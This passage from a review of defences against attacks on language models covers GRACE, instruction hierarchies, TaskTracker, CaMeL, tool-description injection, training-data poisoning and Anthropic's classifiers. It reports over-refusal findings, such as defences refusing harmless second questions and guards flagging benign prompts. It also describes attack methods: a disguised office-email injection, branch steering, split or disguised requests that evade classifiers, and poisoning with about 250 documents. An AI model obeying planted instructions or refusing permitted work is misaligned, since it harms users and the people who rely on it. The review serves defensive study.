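The preference term $L_{\text{pref}}$ is close to DPO, but it gives the frozen reference copy an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 so that the model can move away from a reference that is itself unsafe. A weight of 0.5 worked best. The separation term penalises safe answers that lie closer than $M=2$ to an unsafe or jailbreak answer, and the merging term penalises unsafe and jailbreak answers that lie more than $\delta=1$ apart.

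Suppose a safe answer is a distance of 1.5 from an unsafe answer and 0.5 from a jailbreak answer, and the unsafe and jailbreak answers are 2 apart. The separation penalties are then 0.5 and 1.5, and the merging penalty is 1. All three penalties are zero once the safe answer is at least 2 from both of the others and the unsafe and jailbreak answers are within 1 of each other.

The case for GRACE starts from the small effect of preference training alone. DPO lowered the attack success rate from 67.4% to 63.8% on Llama-3 8B and from 65.1% to 61.7% on DeepSeek 7B. GRACE lowered it from 64.8% to 38.7% on Vicuna-1.5, a larger drop but on a different model, so these figures don't directly compare the two methods. The starting rates are also strange, because the paper describes Llama-3 as comparatively resistant and Vicuna as especially vulnerable, yet Llama-3 8B starts with the higher rate. The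 two tests may have used different prompts or scoring.

### The size of GRACE's effect

The paper gives several figures for the improvement. The abstract claims a reduction in ASR of up to 39%, and the list of contributions gives 35–39% across all categories. A later passage calls this range an "absolute" reduction, while an appendix gives up to 30%. On Vicuna, ASR falls by 26.1 percentage points, or 40% of the starting rate.

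Most of these figures are consistent if 35–39% is a relative reduction and the word "absolute" is a mistake. An absolute reduction of 35 to 39 points would have brought Vicuna's rate down to between 26% and 30%, but it fell only to 38.7%. DPO's relative reduction was about 5%, so GRACE would be roughly seven times as effective, which fits the paper's claim that it outperforms DPO by a factor of six to eight. "Up to 30%" may refer to percentage points, since the largest fall in any category on Vicuna was 29 points.

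An attack success rate of 38.7% is high whichever description is right, because an attacker with two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time.

### How a frozen model could give different answers

Khanna and colleagues say that GRACE freezes the base model and trains only the pooling weights and an "alignment head". This conflicts with their claim that it reshapes the model's internal geometry. If the weights of every layer stay fixed, a given text produces the same activations before and after training. The pooling weights, one for each of the 32 layers in Llama-3 8B, only change how GRACE averages those activations. Training can find an average in which safe and unsafe answers look further apart, but it doesn't change the model's internal geometry.

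Any change in the answers must therefore come from the head, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of what the head does. In one place, it says the head "replaces or augments" the original decoding layer, which turns activations into token probabilities. Elsewhere, it says GRACE leaves decoding untouched and needs no extra decoder or classifier head. If decoding were untouched, the same model would generate tokens in the same way, so the attack success rate should change only by chance, and chance would not explain a fall of 26 points.

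The results are possible if the new head takes part in generation. But then the model as a whole is no longer frozen, and the head could affect ordinary answers as well as harmful ones. Khanna and colleagues report no loss of performance on clean prompts, but they give no figures for it and list instruction-following benchmarks among the tests they didn't run. They also don't report how often the model refuses harmless prompts. They score attacks by looking for refusals, so a head that made the model refuse more often on all kinds of prompts could lower the attack success rate considerably.

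### Topic and format as an explanation

The separation and merging terms have the same data problem as many probes, because their three classes come from the same mismatched datasets as in AVQI. A typical safe example names the capital of Hungary, while a typical jailbreak example begins by telling the model to ignore its instructions. The model could learn to separate these by recognising quiz questions, without learning anything about safety. The safe class also contains factual answers rather than refusals, although the researchers want a model to refuse under attack.

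The preference term has better data. Each training pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt, so topic can't explain the difference between them. But the two geometric terms, GRACE's main addition to DPO, depend on the mismatched classes.

Khanna and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn, but they reported the effect on the separation of the classes and on AVQI, not on the attack success rate. They showed that a loss designed to separate the classes does so by their own measure. They did not show how much of Vicuna's improvement would have remained without the geometric terms, with only the preference term and the new head.

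In response to concerns about generalisation, the GRACE paper reports that training on only some families of attack still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 35–39% on others. This would be good evidence that GRACE doesn't rely narrowly on particular wording, but the paper doesn't name the held-out families. Training stopped when the ASR stopped improving, but the paper doesn't say which prompts were used to measure it. If these included test prompts, the results would be somewhat too favourable. A better test would use harmful and harmless prompts matched for topic and format, and would report refusals of the harmless ones.

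### Evidence beyond forbidden content

Almost all of this evidence concerns ethical risk. Sentinel, MTK and the layer-skipping method detect requests for forbidden content. Sentinel reached 91% on a collection called a prompt injection benchmark, but the prompts in it request material that is illegal or against policy. None of these tests measures whether a probe can detect a harmless instruction planted in a document, where there would be no harmful intent to recognise. Circuit breakers need a set of text that the model should never write, and a poem requested by a planted instruction would not belong in that set.

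LAT comes closer to covering attacks during training, because it can weaken backdoors planted by poisoned data. The backdoors in the main experiments triggered harmful answers, though, so the failures were still ethical ones. In principle, the same method could train a model to solve maths problems correctly even when its internal representations are changed, with the right solution as the desired answer $y$.

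GRACE is the only method here with results reported as covering all three risks. But ALKALI's scoring doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or whose instructions the model followed, so GRACE's lower attack figures aren't evidence of better accuracy or resistance to hijacking.

Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) developed ARREST, which steers a model's activations towards states that are both safe and factual. A separate network learns to recognise when the activations have drifted towards an unsafe or false answer, then corrects them without changing the model's weights. The researchers argue that unsafe and false answers have a common cause in the activations and shouldn't be treated as separate alignment problems. If they are right, ethical and functional risks may not need entirely different defences.

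Success on both tasks would not prove a common cause, however, because a network trained on both unsafe and false answers could learn a separate correction for each. Stronger evidence would be that a network trained only on unsafe answers also made the model more truthful. Most of these factual errors also occur without an attacker. Steering might correct such an error if the model already holds the right answer somewhere in its activations. It would probably help less when a planted document contains a false claim about something the model never learned, because the model would have no true answer to steer towards.

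## Defences for hijacked instructions and degraded performance

A detector of harmful content can miss both of these failures, because a planted instruction or a wrong answer may contain nothing forbidden. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send a message that its user had not requested. One successful entry looked like an ordinary office email, in which a supposed colleague asked for a confirmation to be sent to a contact and offered pizza and beer in return. Even classifiers built to detect injections caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks, while a language model prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%.

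Such an email is an attack because of where the instruction comes from. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues argue in *Get my drift?* (2024) that a model should never carry out an instruction, even a harmless one, that it finds in material the user only wanted it to read. They compare this to a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory may hold data or runnable code, but not both. A planted falsehood is harder still to catch because it need not contain an instruction.

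### Training a model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's input. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the application's developer, the user, and the output of tools such as a search engine or mailbox. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues first trained a model to follow such a hierarchy in 2024, using GPT-3.5 and a ranking with three levels.

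Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, define the ranking formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and $C_i$ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source $i$, counting down from the highest priority. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

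The rule for resolving conflicts between instructions, if read literally, would let many injections through. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a request for a confirmation message. The model can do both in one response, so the instructions don't conflict and the rule allows both. The rule would block the email's request only if a higher-ranked instruction specified that tool output is only data. A trained model may well learn to treat tool output this way, but the rule itself doesn't require it.

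Guo and colleagues built their training tasks from simple high-priority instructions, such as including a certain word or keeping a password secret. A short program checks whether the model followed the instruction. During training, a second model without safety restrictions writes a lower-priority message, tests it on the current version of the model and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of tries. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for keeping to the higher-priority instruction. Because the tasks are easy, a failure usually means that the model ranked the instructions wrongly, rather than that the task was too hard. The checking program is also harder to fool than a judge model.

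The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a harder test, 127 paid attackers refined their messages over many attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52, up from 33). Adding a copy of the model to monitor the output lowered their success rate to 7.1%. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own model, and the paid attackers worked on the same kinds of task used in training. The 16 tests were broader and included kinds of task absent from training. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. An attacker model that the researchers trained against the finished defence also became steadily more successful.

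A model can score well on secret-keeping tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Leaving these requests out made the model slightly more robust (95.7%), but its score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these requests included, the trained model won fewer chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model (66% instead of 71%).

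Ranking instructions by priority can also reduce ethical risk. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts injections, system prompt leaks and jailbreaks as ranking failures whenever they override a higher-priority instruction. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, the training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. One defence can therefore act on both semantic and ethical failures, which is evidence against the idea that each needs a separate defence.

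Models trained to rank instructions by priority still do so unreliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to lower-priority requests. Some of the apparent gains from training may also reflect greater caution. The five-level study tested a method that marks each token's vector with the token's source, and found that it mainly changed how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts.

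### Shortcuts in trained defences

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested two fine-tuning defences against injection, using only harmless prompts. StruQ trains a model to take instructions from one marked field of the prompt and treat the other as data, and SecAlign extends this with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In many training sets the planted instruction comes late in the prompt, so a model can score well by treating whatever comes last as suspect.

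To test for this, the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table gives the results on MMLU.

| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
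| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

The paper describes the undefended results as coming from questions asked one at a time, but it also says that every model took both kinds of test. The safest comparison is therefore between the first and second questions within a defended model. The gap there is very large, so a user who asks two questions at once would often get only one answer.

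Li and colleagues also report that a single word common in attacks, such as "override", can raise false refusals by external guard models by up to 50 percentage points. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing such words, but the two sets differ in more than those words. When the researchers removed the words from the same 113 prompts, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words account for only about 11 points. For ProtectAI v2, another guard, the rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, which is much stronger evidence that a guard relies on the words as a shortcut. The fine-tuned models refused no more than 16% of these prompts.

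The paper's third claim, that the defences do badly on unfamiliar topics, is weaker. The accuracy figures behind it average the first and second questions, so the position effect accounts for much of the loss. On the first question alone, the defences lowered MMLU accuracy by 8 to 13 points for Llama 3 and about 15 for Mistral. Unfamiliar topics could explain this drop, but so could general damage from fine-tuning or the difficulty of answering two questions at once.

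Because of these shortcuts, a defence against hijacking can itself cause functional failures. They could also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service, since a few suspicious words might get an ordinary document blocked.

### Detecting a change of task

TaskTracker, the method in *Get my drift?*, looks for the effect of an injection on the model instead of for suspicious text. It records the activation of the last token twice, once after the user's request and once after the request and the retrieved document together, then subtracts:

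$$\Delta = h(\text{request}+\text{document}) - h(\text{request})$$

A linear probe classifies the difference as clean or poisoned. The probe was trained on ordinary tasks planted in paragraphs of text, with no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, but it detected both in testing. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on each of six open models from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

One test comes close to separating instructions from topic. It compared paragraphs containing the same question, either with an instruction to answer it or as a natural part of the prose. On the smallest model, probes on early layers had an AUROC of about 0.6, while probes from the middle layers onwards reached 0.99 or slightly higher. The instructions all introduced the question with the same set phrase, which the other paragraphs lacked. But a probe that only matched that phrase should have done better in the early layers,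 so the later layers probably represent something closer to an instruction.

TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder private dataset that included long documents, several languages and code. Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier, reached 0.959, but it had been trained on similar data. After retraining on such data, TaskTracker reached 0.989.

The size of the change in activations was similar whether or not the model went on to obey the planted instruction, so TaskTracker can give an early warning but will also flag documents that the model would have handled correctly. *DriftNet* (2026) instead examines the whole sequence of an assistant's actions for signs that the assistant has left the user's task. It is designed not to flag cases where the assistant read an injection and refused to follow it. But the evidence may appear only after the first harmful action.

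TaskTracker was one of the defences in the LLMail-Inject contest, where the attackers knew how each defence worked. About 29,000 distinct entries made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000 of those escaped detection, so the defences together stopped roughly nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have worked. This combined figure doesn't show how much TaskTracker contributed.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

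CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what an injection can do even if nobody detects it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts: a privileged model that plans the work from the user's request, a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools, and an interpreter that carries out the plan and checks each action against a security policy.

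Suppose a user asks the assistant to find her accountant's latest email and send him the file he wants. An attacker has forged that email, requesting the payroll file and giving a new address to send it to.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the name of the file, and sends the file to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
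2. The interpreter runs the search and labels the email as outside material. Anything taken from the email keeps this label.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the name of the payroll file. The request to use a new address has no effect, because the program has no step that takes an address from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. An outside email chose the file, and only staff may read payroll data, so the interpreter blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it.

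The forged email influenced a value in the program but couldn't add a step. The last step is protected only if someone has written a suitable policy. If the policy let the accountant receive any file, he would get the payroll data by mistake, though the attacker still wouldn't.

The same source reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report a completion rate of 67% and attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They also note that CaMeL needs two models, which adds cost and delay, and that a large organisation may have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools.

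CaMeL does little to reduce functional risk. If the user had asked only for a summary of the email, the quarantined model could return a false one, and the interpreter would have no action to block. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary could also repeat the planted instruction to the user, who might then follow it.

Several later designs rely on similar labels. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the common aim as controlling what untrusted data may influence, since harm can come from influence as well as content. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces fixed rules based on those labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in FIDES's secrecy guarantee, which doesn't cover leaks through the program's choices. If an assistant emails "yes" when a secret figure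 is above a million and "no" otherwise, the recipient learns whether the figure is above a million even though the program never copied it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the ban on tools for the model that reads documents. That model can use tools freely until it reads something from an untrusted website. Its label then changes, and the software stops it from writing to places reserved for trusted data.

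Fixed plans are harder to use when an assistant operates a computer through its screen, because the assistant can't predict what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner include branches for different possibilities in the plan. An attacker can then try "branch steering", changing what is on the screen so that the plan follows a permitted branch that the user wouldn't want. The two open agents in the study completed only 24.4% and 28.7% of their tasks without isolation, so the study provides little evidence of how much isolation would reduce a stronger agent's performance.

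### The same attack through another channel

An attacker who publishes a tool controls both its output and the description the model reads to learn what the tool does. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, May 2026) used AgentDojo to place the same attack text in one or the other. Across 13 models, in 45% of model pairs, the one that seemed safer when the attack was in the output seemed less safe when it was in the description. The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

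They compared three defences on the banking tasks, using three of the models.

| Defence | ASR through tool outputs | ASR through tool descriptions | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking tool output as data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the prompt after a tool's output reminds the model of its task. This cut the success rate of attacks placed in tool outputs by more than two fifths, but gave no protection against attacks placed in tool descriptions. Marking tool output as data had almost no effect on either kind of attack. This was expected for descriptions, since the markers don't cover them.

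The filter withholds tools that the task doesn't seem to need. If it withholds the attacker's tool, neither the tool's description nor its output reaches the model, which would explain why both rates fell to zero. But the filter also sharply reduced task completion. The completion rates correspond to 31 of 48 tasks without a defence and 13 of 48 with the filter. By the same calculation, the model completed only four more tasks when the prompt was repeated than without a defence, which could be chance.

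The result also matters for designs like CaMeL, because the privileged model has to know which tools exist before it can plan. A malicious tool description could therefore reach the one model that the design protects from untrusted text. Developers would need to approve tool descriptions in advance, as they would other code.

### Whether injection can be eliminated

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its view in December 2025 in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He explains that developers can properly fix SQL injection because databases can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such boundary. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", and warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

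He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. The most important protections are then fixed limits on its actions that don't depend on a model's judgement. A simple rule is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that an assistant processing a stranger's email can do only what the stranger could. Marking data and training models to rank instructions still help by making attacks less likely to succeed. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the task.

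This position is compatible with CaMeL's results, and David C cites CaMeL as an early example of secure design. CaMeL limits the consequences when a model confuses data with instructions, but it doesn't make either of its models better at telling the two apart.

### Protecting training data

Poisoned training data creates a fault in the model before it starts work, so limits on its actions don't help. Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who could have changed it. Developers can also detect tampering with an approved document by storing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, but a hash can't show that the document was malicious from the start. Provenance is more useful once developers find a poisoned example, because they can remove everything else from the same source and retrain.

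Screening means looking for bad examples before training. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack at every model size, which makes screening difficult. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker can plant 2,500 to compensate. A perplexity filter might catch documents that train a model to produce gibberish, but not fluent ones that contain false claims. Removing duplicates and limiting the amount of text from any one source would at least make the attacker work harder.

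Some robust training methods divide the data among several models and take a vote on the answer. Suppose each of 11 models trains on a separate part, and nine give the right answer while two give the same wrong one. An attacker must change four votes to reverse the result. Each document affects only one model, so three poisoned documents can never be enough. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of at least 500 votes, and training that many large language models is impractical. In practice, one document rarely corrupts a whole model, so even a small group might resist more poisoned documents than the guarantee covers, but each model would learn from much less data.

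Developers can also try to remove a backdoor after training. Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor by training the model further on clean data, and other researchers weakened one with latent adversarial training. Neither experiment used a backdoor that made factual answers wrong, so it is uncertain how well these methods would protect accuracy.

### Checking answers

An application can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. As with SmoothLLM, voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of five independent answers is right 94% of the time if each answer has an 80% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore corrects random errors, but not an attack that pushes every answer in the same direction.

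Rewording the input helps if it removes the attack. A rewrite that kept only the facts needed to solve a maths problem would drop CatAttack's irrelevant sentences, and might also drop a backdoor's trigger phrase. A misleading number that looks like part of the problem would probably remain. For answers based on retrieved documents, the application can have the model answer from each document separately and use the majority answer. One planted page among five controls only one of the five answers, but an attacker who can plant three pages can control the final answer.

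Checking an answer independently is more reliable where the task allows it. Software can substitute a solution back into an equation or run generated code against tests in an isolated environment. Code from a backdoored assistant may pass the tests and still be insecure, so it also needs a security check. Reading the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks, since the backdoors in *DecepChain* produce plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

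A checker can compare each claim in a factual answer with the passage the model cites. This catches a summary that misrepresents its source, but not a falsehood that the attacker planted in the source. Checking a second source helps only if the attacker doesn't control that one too. If the checker is a language model, it could also follow an instruction planted in the text it reads, so it should have no access to tools.

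There is little measured evidence that these checks work against deliberate attacks. Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Sakib and colleagues studied defences against injection, and measured accuracy or task completion mainly to see how much those defences reduced it. A direct test would use attacks to lower a model's accuracy on questions with known answers, then measure how much of the lost accuracy each check restored and how often it rejected correct answers.

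## Direct comparisons of defences, and evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have measured defences against jailbreaks far more often than checks on accuracy. A few studies test several jailbreak defences against the same attacks, and Anthropic has published figures from its own products.

### Five defences, tested one at a time

Feiyue Xu and colleagues tested five defences against 13 attacks in *SoK*, a May 2026 systematisation of jailbreak research that shares its short title with the 2025 study of guardrails. They attacked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using harmful goals from HarmBench.

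Three of the defences work on text. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, Llama Guard screens the prompt, and Aligner has a second model rewrite the answer. The other two are circuit breakers and Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads the activations a prompt produces. For each defence the researchers report the relative fall in attack success rate, so a drop from 60% to 15% counts as a 75% reduction. The averages in the table are simple means of the published results for the 13 attacks.

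| Defence | Mean fall in ASR, Mistral | Mean fall in ASR, Llama | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | None | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | None | None | 0.2 s |

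On Mistral, the two defences that use activations did best. On Llama, Self-Reminder, which adds a few sentences to the system prompt, did about as well as Hidden State Guard and better than circuit breakers. The researchers attribute the difference to Self-Reminder's reliance on the model's own safety training, which is weaker in Mistral. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as whether the defence used activations.

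Hidden State Guard was clearly weak against two attacks. It cut successful attacks by ActorBreaker, which spreads an attack over several turns, by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. For MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, the cuts were 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama, compared with 87% and 72% for Llama Guard. The two guards might work well together, but the researchers tested each defence alone and left combinations for later work.

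It is also unclear whether Hidden State Guard is an internal defence. The paper's discussion describes it as analysing the model's own hidden representations, but its table of defences lists it as an input filter that needs an extra language model and only black-box access to the protected one. The extra memory it uses is consistent with the table. If the guard reads a second model's activations, it is a surface defence. Its results would then be good evidence that activations are a better basis for classifying prompts than a guard model's written verdict, but not that a defender needs access to the protected model's internals.

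The researchers measured usefulness on Llama with maths, logic and factual questions. Circuit breakers lowered accuracy slightly, and Aligner lowered it more because rewriting a correct answer can make it wrong. The other three defences had little effect. Maths problems rarely look dangerous, so this is a poor test of over-refusal, and the study reports no over-refusal rate.

The attacks were not designed to beat these defences either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, have defeated many published defences of both kinds.

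### Which combinations of text filters help

CASCADE, published by Luo and Han in September 2026, tests combinations of defences. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, but all the defences are input guards, output guards or changes to the input. It therefore can't compare surface defences with internal ones, though it gives a good idea of how much protection text filters can provide together.

The researchers chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They allowed each attack between 5 and 80 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, and counted it as successful on a goal if any attempt worked. At this stage they targeted Vicuna and GPT-3.5, old models that are easy to attack, so that differences between defences would show. They measured answer quality by having a judge model compare answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

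The guard models were Prompt Guard 2 from Meta (86 million parameters), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20 billion), WildGuard (7 billion), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and GuardReasoner (8 billion). Any guard could block a request.

| Defences | Mean fall in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added model size | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: Prompt Guard, WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |
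| Input: Prompt Guard, Safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% | 20.1 billion | 0.23 s |
| Input: Prompt Guard, WildGuard, Safeguard | 94.2% | −9.9% | 27.1 billion | 0.27 s |
| Output: Llama Guard, WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% | 15.0 billion | 0.13 s |
| Self-Reminder, then Llama Guard and WildGuard on output | 83.7% | −9.2% | 15.0 billion | None |
| Prompt Guard and Safeguard on input, Llama Guard and WildGuard on output | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
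| Prompt Guard and Safeguard on input, Self-Reminder, then three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |

Using both input and output guards helped because they caught different attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, succeeded on about half the goals when Prompt Guard and Safeguard checked the input. Adding two output guards reduced this to 4%. SequentialBreak, which buries the request in a series of harmless ones, succeeded on about 55% of goals with only the output guards, and on 16% to 20% with both input and output guards.

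Adding Self-Reminder to the two output guards gave no further protection and lowered answer quality further. A perplexity filter cut the success rate of one attack, which uses gibberish suffixes, from over 90% to 2% or less, but it didn't lower the rate for any of the other four attacks. Adding the filter to the three input guards raised the mean reduction by only 1.2 points and lowered answer quality by another 1.6 points.

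The 94.6% in the table may be off by a few points. Prompt Guard and Safeguard alone stopped every attempt by an attack called Adaptive, yet the attack achieved 3% of its goals once the output guards were added. Adding guards can't let more attacks through if any single guard can block an attack. The published rates would fit a run that used the perplexity filter in place of Prompt Guard.

Luo and Han then tried three recommended combinations on newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 goals from HarmBench. The mean reductions ranged from 85% to 100%. They also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The undefended models refused none of these prompts, Prompt Guard with WildGuard blocked three, and the two larger combinations blocked 18 to 20.

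The averages for the newer models depend heavily on a few goals. On undefended GPT-5.4-mini, the suffix attack succeeded on four goals and Adaptive on 148. The average weights the two attacks equally, so blocking one of the four goals changes it as much as blocking 37 of the 148.

The researchers left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. They also say that providers may tighten the filters on an account after repeated violations, which makes outside tests hard to repeat. Much of the detailed evidence about these models therefore comes from the companies that sell them.

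### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks about weapons. The classifiers are trained using a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model uses the list to write training examples, and the developers vary these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway. Both are surface defences. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

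Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

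One reported attack seemed to succeed at first, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a fault in the surrounding software then sent users up to 128 more tokens. Even an accurate classifier is of limited use if the application stops the output too late.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained new classifiers for chemical weapons alone. The new system blocked over 95% of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Refusals rose by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more computation. Anthropic didn't have people attack this version in the same way, so the thousands of hours of human testing apply to the prototype and not to the version with the low refusal rate.

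### False alarms when attacks are rare

False alarms already outnumbered catches when one request in 1,000 was an attack, and attacks on a large service may be much rarer. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 95 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Catching every harmful request would add only five catches, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false alarms.

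A cascade changes this sum. A cheap probe reads everything and passes suspicious requests to a more expensive classifier, which makes the final decision. If the probe catches a share $s_1$ of harmful requests and wrongly passes on a share $f_1$ of harmless ones, and the classifier has rates $s_2$ and $f_2$ on the requests it receives, then

$$\text{catches} = 100\,s_1s_2, \qquad \text{false alarms} \approx 10{,}000{,}000\,f_1f_2$$

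The probe can wrongly flag many harmless requests, because a flagged request goes to a classifier for a second check instead of being refused. For example, the probe might catch 98% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. Of the requests it receives, the classifier might then catch 97% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones.

| | One classifier | Probe, then classifier |
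|---|---|---|
| Requests the costly classifier reads | 10 million | About 500,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The cascade catches as many harmful requests with half the false alarms, and the classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, handles only a twentieth as many requests. If the two stages' errors were independent, and the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of what it received, there would be 500 false alarms. That estimate is too low, because the classifier may well make the same mistake as the probe on a chemistry student's question.

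However, the classifier never checks requests that the probe lets through, so if the probe caught only 80% of harmful requests, the whole system could catch at most 80%.

In either design, most alarms are false, so closing an account after one alarm would mostly punish innocent people, whereas blocking one answer is a minor nuisance. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of misuse. With the single classifier, someone who sends 20 harmful requests would trigger about 19 alarms, while someone who sends 20 ordinary ones has about a 2% chance of triggering any. Repeated alarms are weaker evidence against people who work close to a forbidden topic, because their false alarms will tend to repeat.

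### Adding a probe to the text classifiers

Anthropic's second system is a cascade of this kind. Before building it, the company found two weaknesses in its first system. Attackers could split a request into scattered pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't understand it without seeing the question. These attacks also made the model worse at its task. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

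*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. First, an exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. Next, a smaller text classifier screens all traffic and passes on about 10% of it. The final version, which is part internal and part surface, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the system decides from a weighted average of the two scores.

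These figures also come from Anthropic. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

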